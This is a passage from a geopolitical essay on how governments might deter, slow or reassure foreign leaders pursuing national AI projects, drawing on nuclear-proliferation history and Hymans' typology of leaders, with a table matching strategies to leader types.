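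Nobody knows where governments would draw their red lines. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) asks how far an attack on AI infrastructure would escalate a conflict, and whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets if their work supported a war. If a lead of a few months could bring a massive strategic advantage, governments would have little time to learn each other's red lines through negotiation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Such a war would also threaten the supply of chips on which nearly every country's AI plans depend.

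These objections apply to cautious leaders as well as defiant ones. Proud leaders pose a further problem, because explaining the ladder of sabotage in advance, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, means threatening them openly. Clear threats reduce misunderstanding, but they also give a leader something to defy. Private messages, which the Americans tried in Seoul, might keep much of the clarity with less humiliation.

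### Slowing a project by controlling its supplies

Withholding advanced chips can work even if the leader ignores every threat. Similarly, the cancellation of the French plant removed Park's route to plutonium whether or not he still wanted a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest tracking chip sales and adding features that report a chip's location, mainly to prevent smuggling to rogue actors.

Supply controls can also undermine deterrence. Argentina's presidents wanted nuclear technology more when Washington withheld it. A chip embargo might likewise turn a modest national AI programme into a matter of honour, or persuade a leader to pay for an inferior domestic chip industry. The embargo would still slow the project for years, but foreigners would find the resulting industry harder to influence. This risk matters more with a proud leader who never wanted a strategic weapon than with an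 oppositional nationalist who has already decided to build.

### Offering assurance

Assurance is meant to ease a leader's fear that holding back will leave the country defenceless. Park had such assurance from the United States, and his officials began to talk about nuclear weapons again when Carter planned to reduce it.

The country leading in AI would have to convince others that it won't use its advantage to dominate them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could make such a promise believable. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specification for how a model should behave. But trained models don't always follow their specifications, and governments still lack reliable ways to verify one another's claims about AI systems. The paper also raises the possibility that such commitments could help adversaries coerce the United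 States.

A protector can offer an ally something simpler, such as a contract for continued access to its best models. Washington's order in June 2026 to suspend foreigners' access made such promises harder to believe. An oppositional nationalist would probably sign the contract but keep working on a national replacement, much as Park kept his missiles.

### Which approach suits which leader

Deterring a leader from launching a project, slowing the project and reassuring the leader can be conflicting aims. A chip embargo slows the project but frightens the leader, while a generous supply contract reassures the leader but may speed up the work. The best approach depends on the type of leader. The entries in the table are inferences from Hymans' theory and assume that the leader is considering a bid for strategic advantage.

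| Type of leader | Deter the decision | Slow the project | Offer assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppositional nationalist | Threaten privately, early and with near certainty | Probably the most reliable approach | Useful, though the leader may keep working on a replacement |
| Oppositional subaltern | Seldom necessary, and may drive the leader to another protector | Seldom necessary | The most suitable approach, but the protector must keep renewing it |
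| Sportsmanlike nationalist | Likely to backfire if public | Likely to increase the wish for autonomy | Works best through rules that bind every country equally |
| Sportsmanlike subaltern | Ordinary costs are enough | Seldom necessary | A dependable supply on good terms is enough |

Sportsmanlike nationalists may need less pressure than they seem to. Hymans expects them to moderate their policies if they see that those policies could start a spiral of conflict ending in nuclear weapons. Calmly explaining to them how a rival sees their data centres might therefore achieve more than a threat.

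A foreign government will often be unsure which type of nationalist it faces, since both demand autonomy and resent interference. Treating a sportsmanlike nationalist as a dangerous enemy could provoke the hostility it was meant to prevent, so there is a case for trying assurance and private warnings first. But the AI project may already have succeeded by the time the government learns the leader's intentions.
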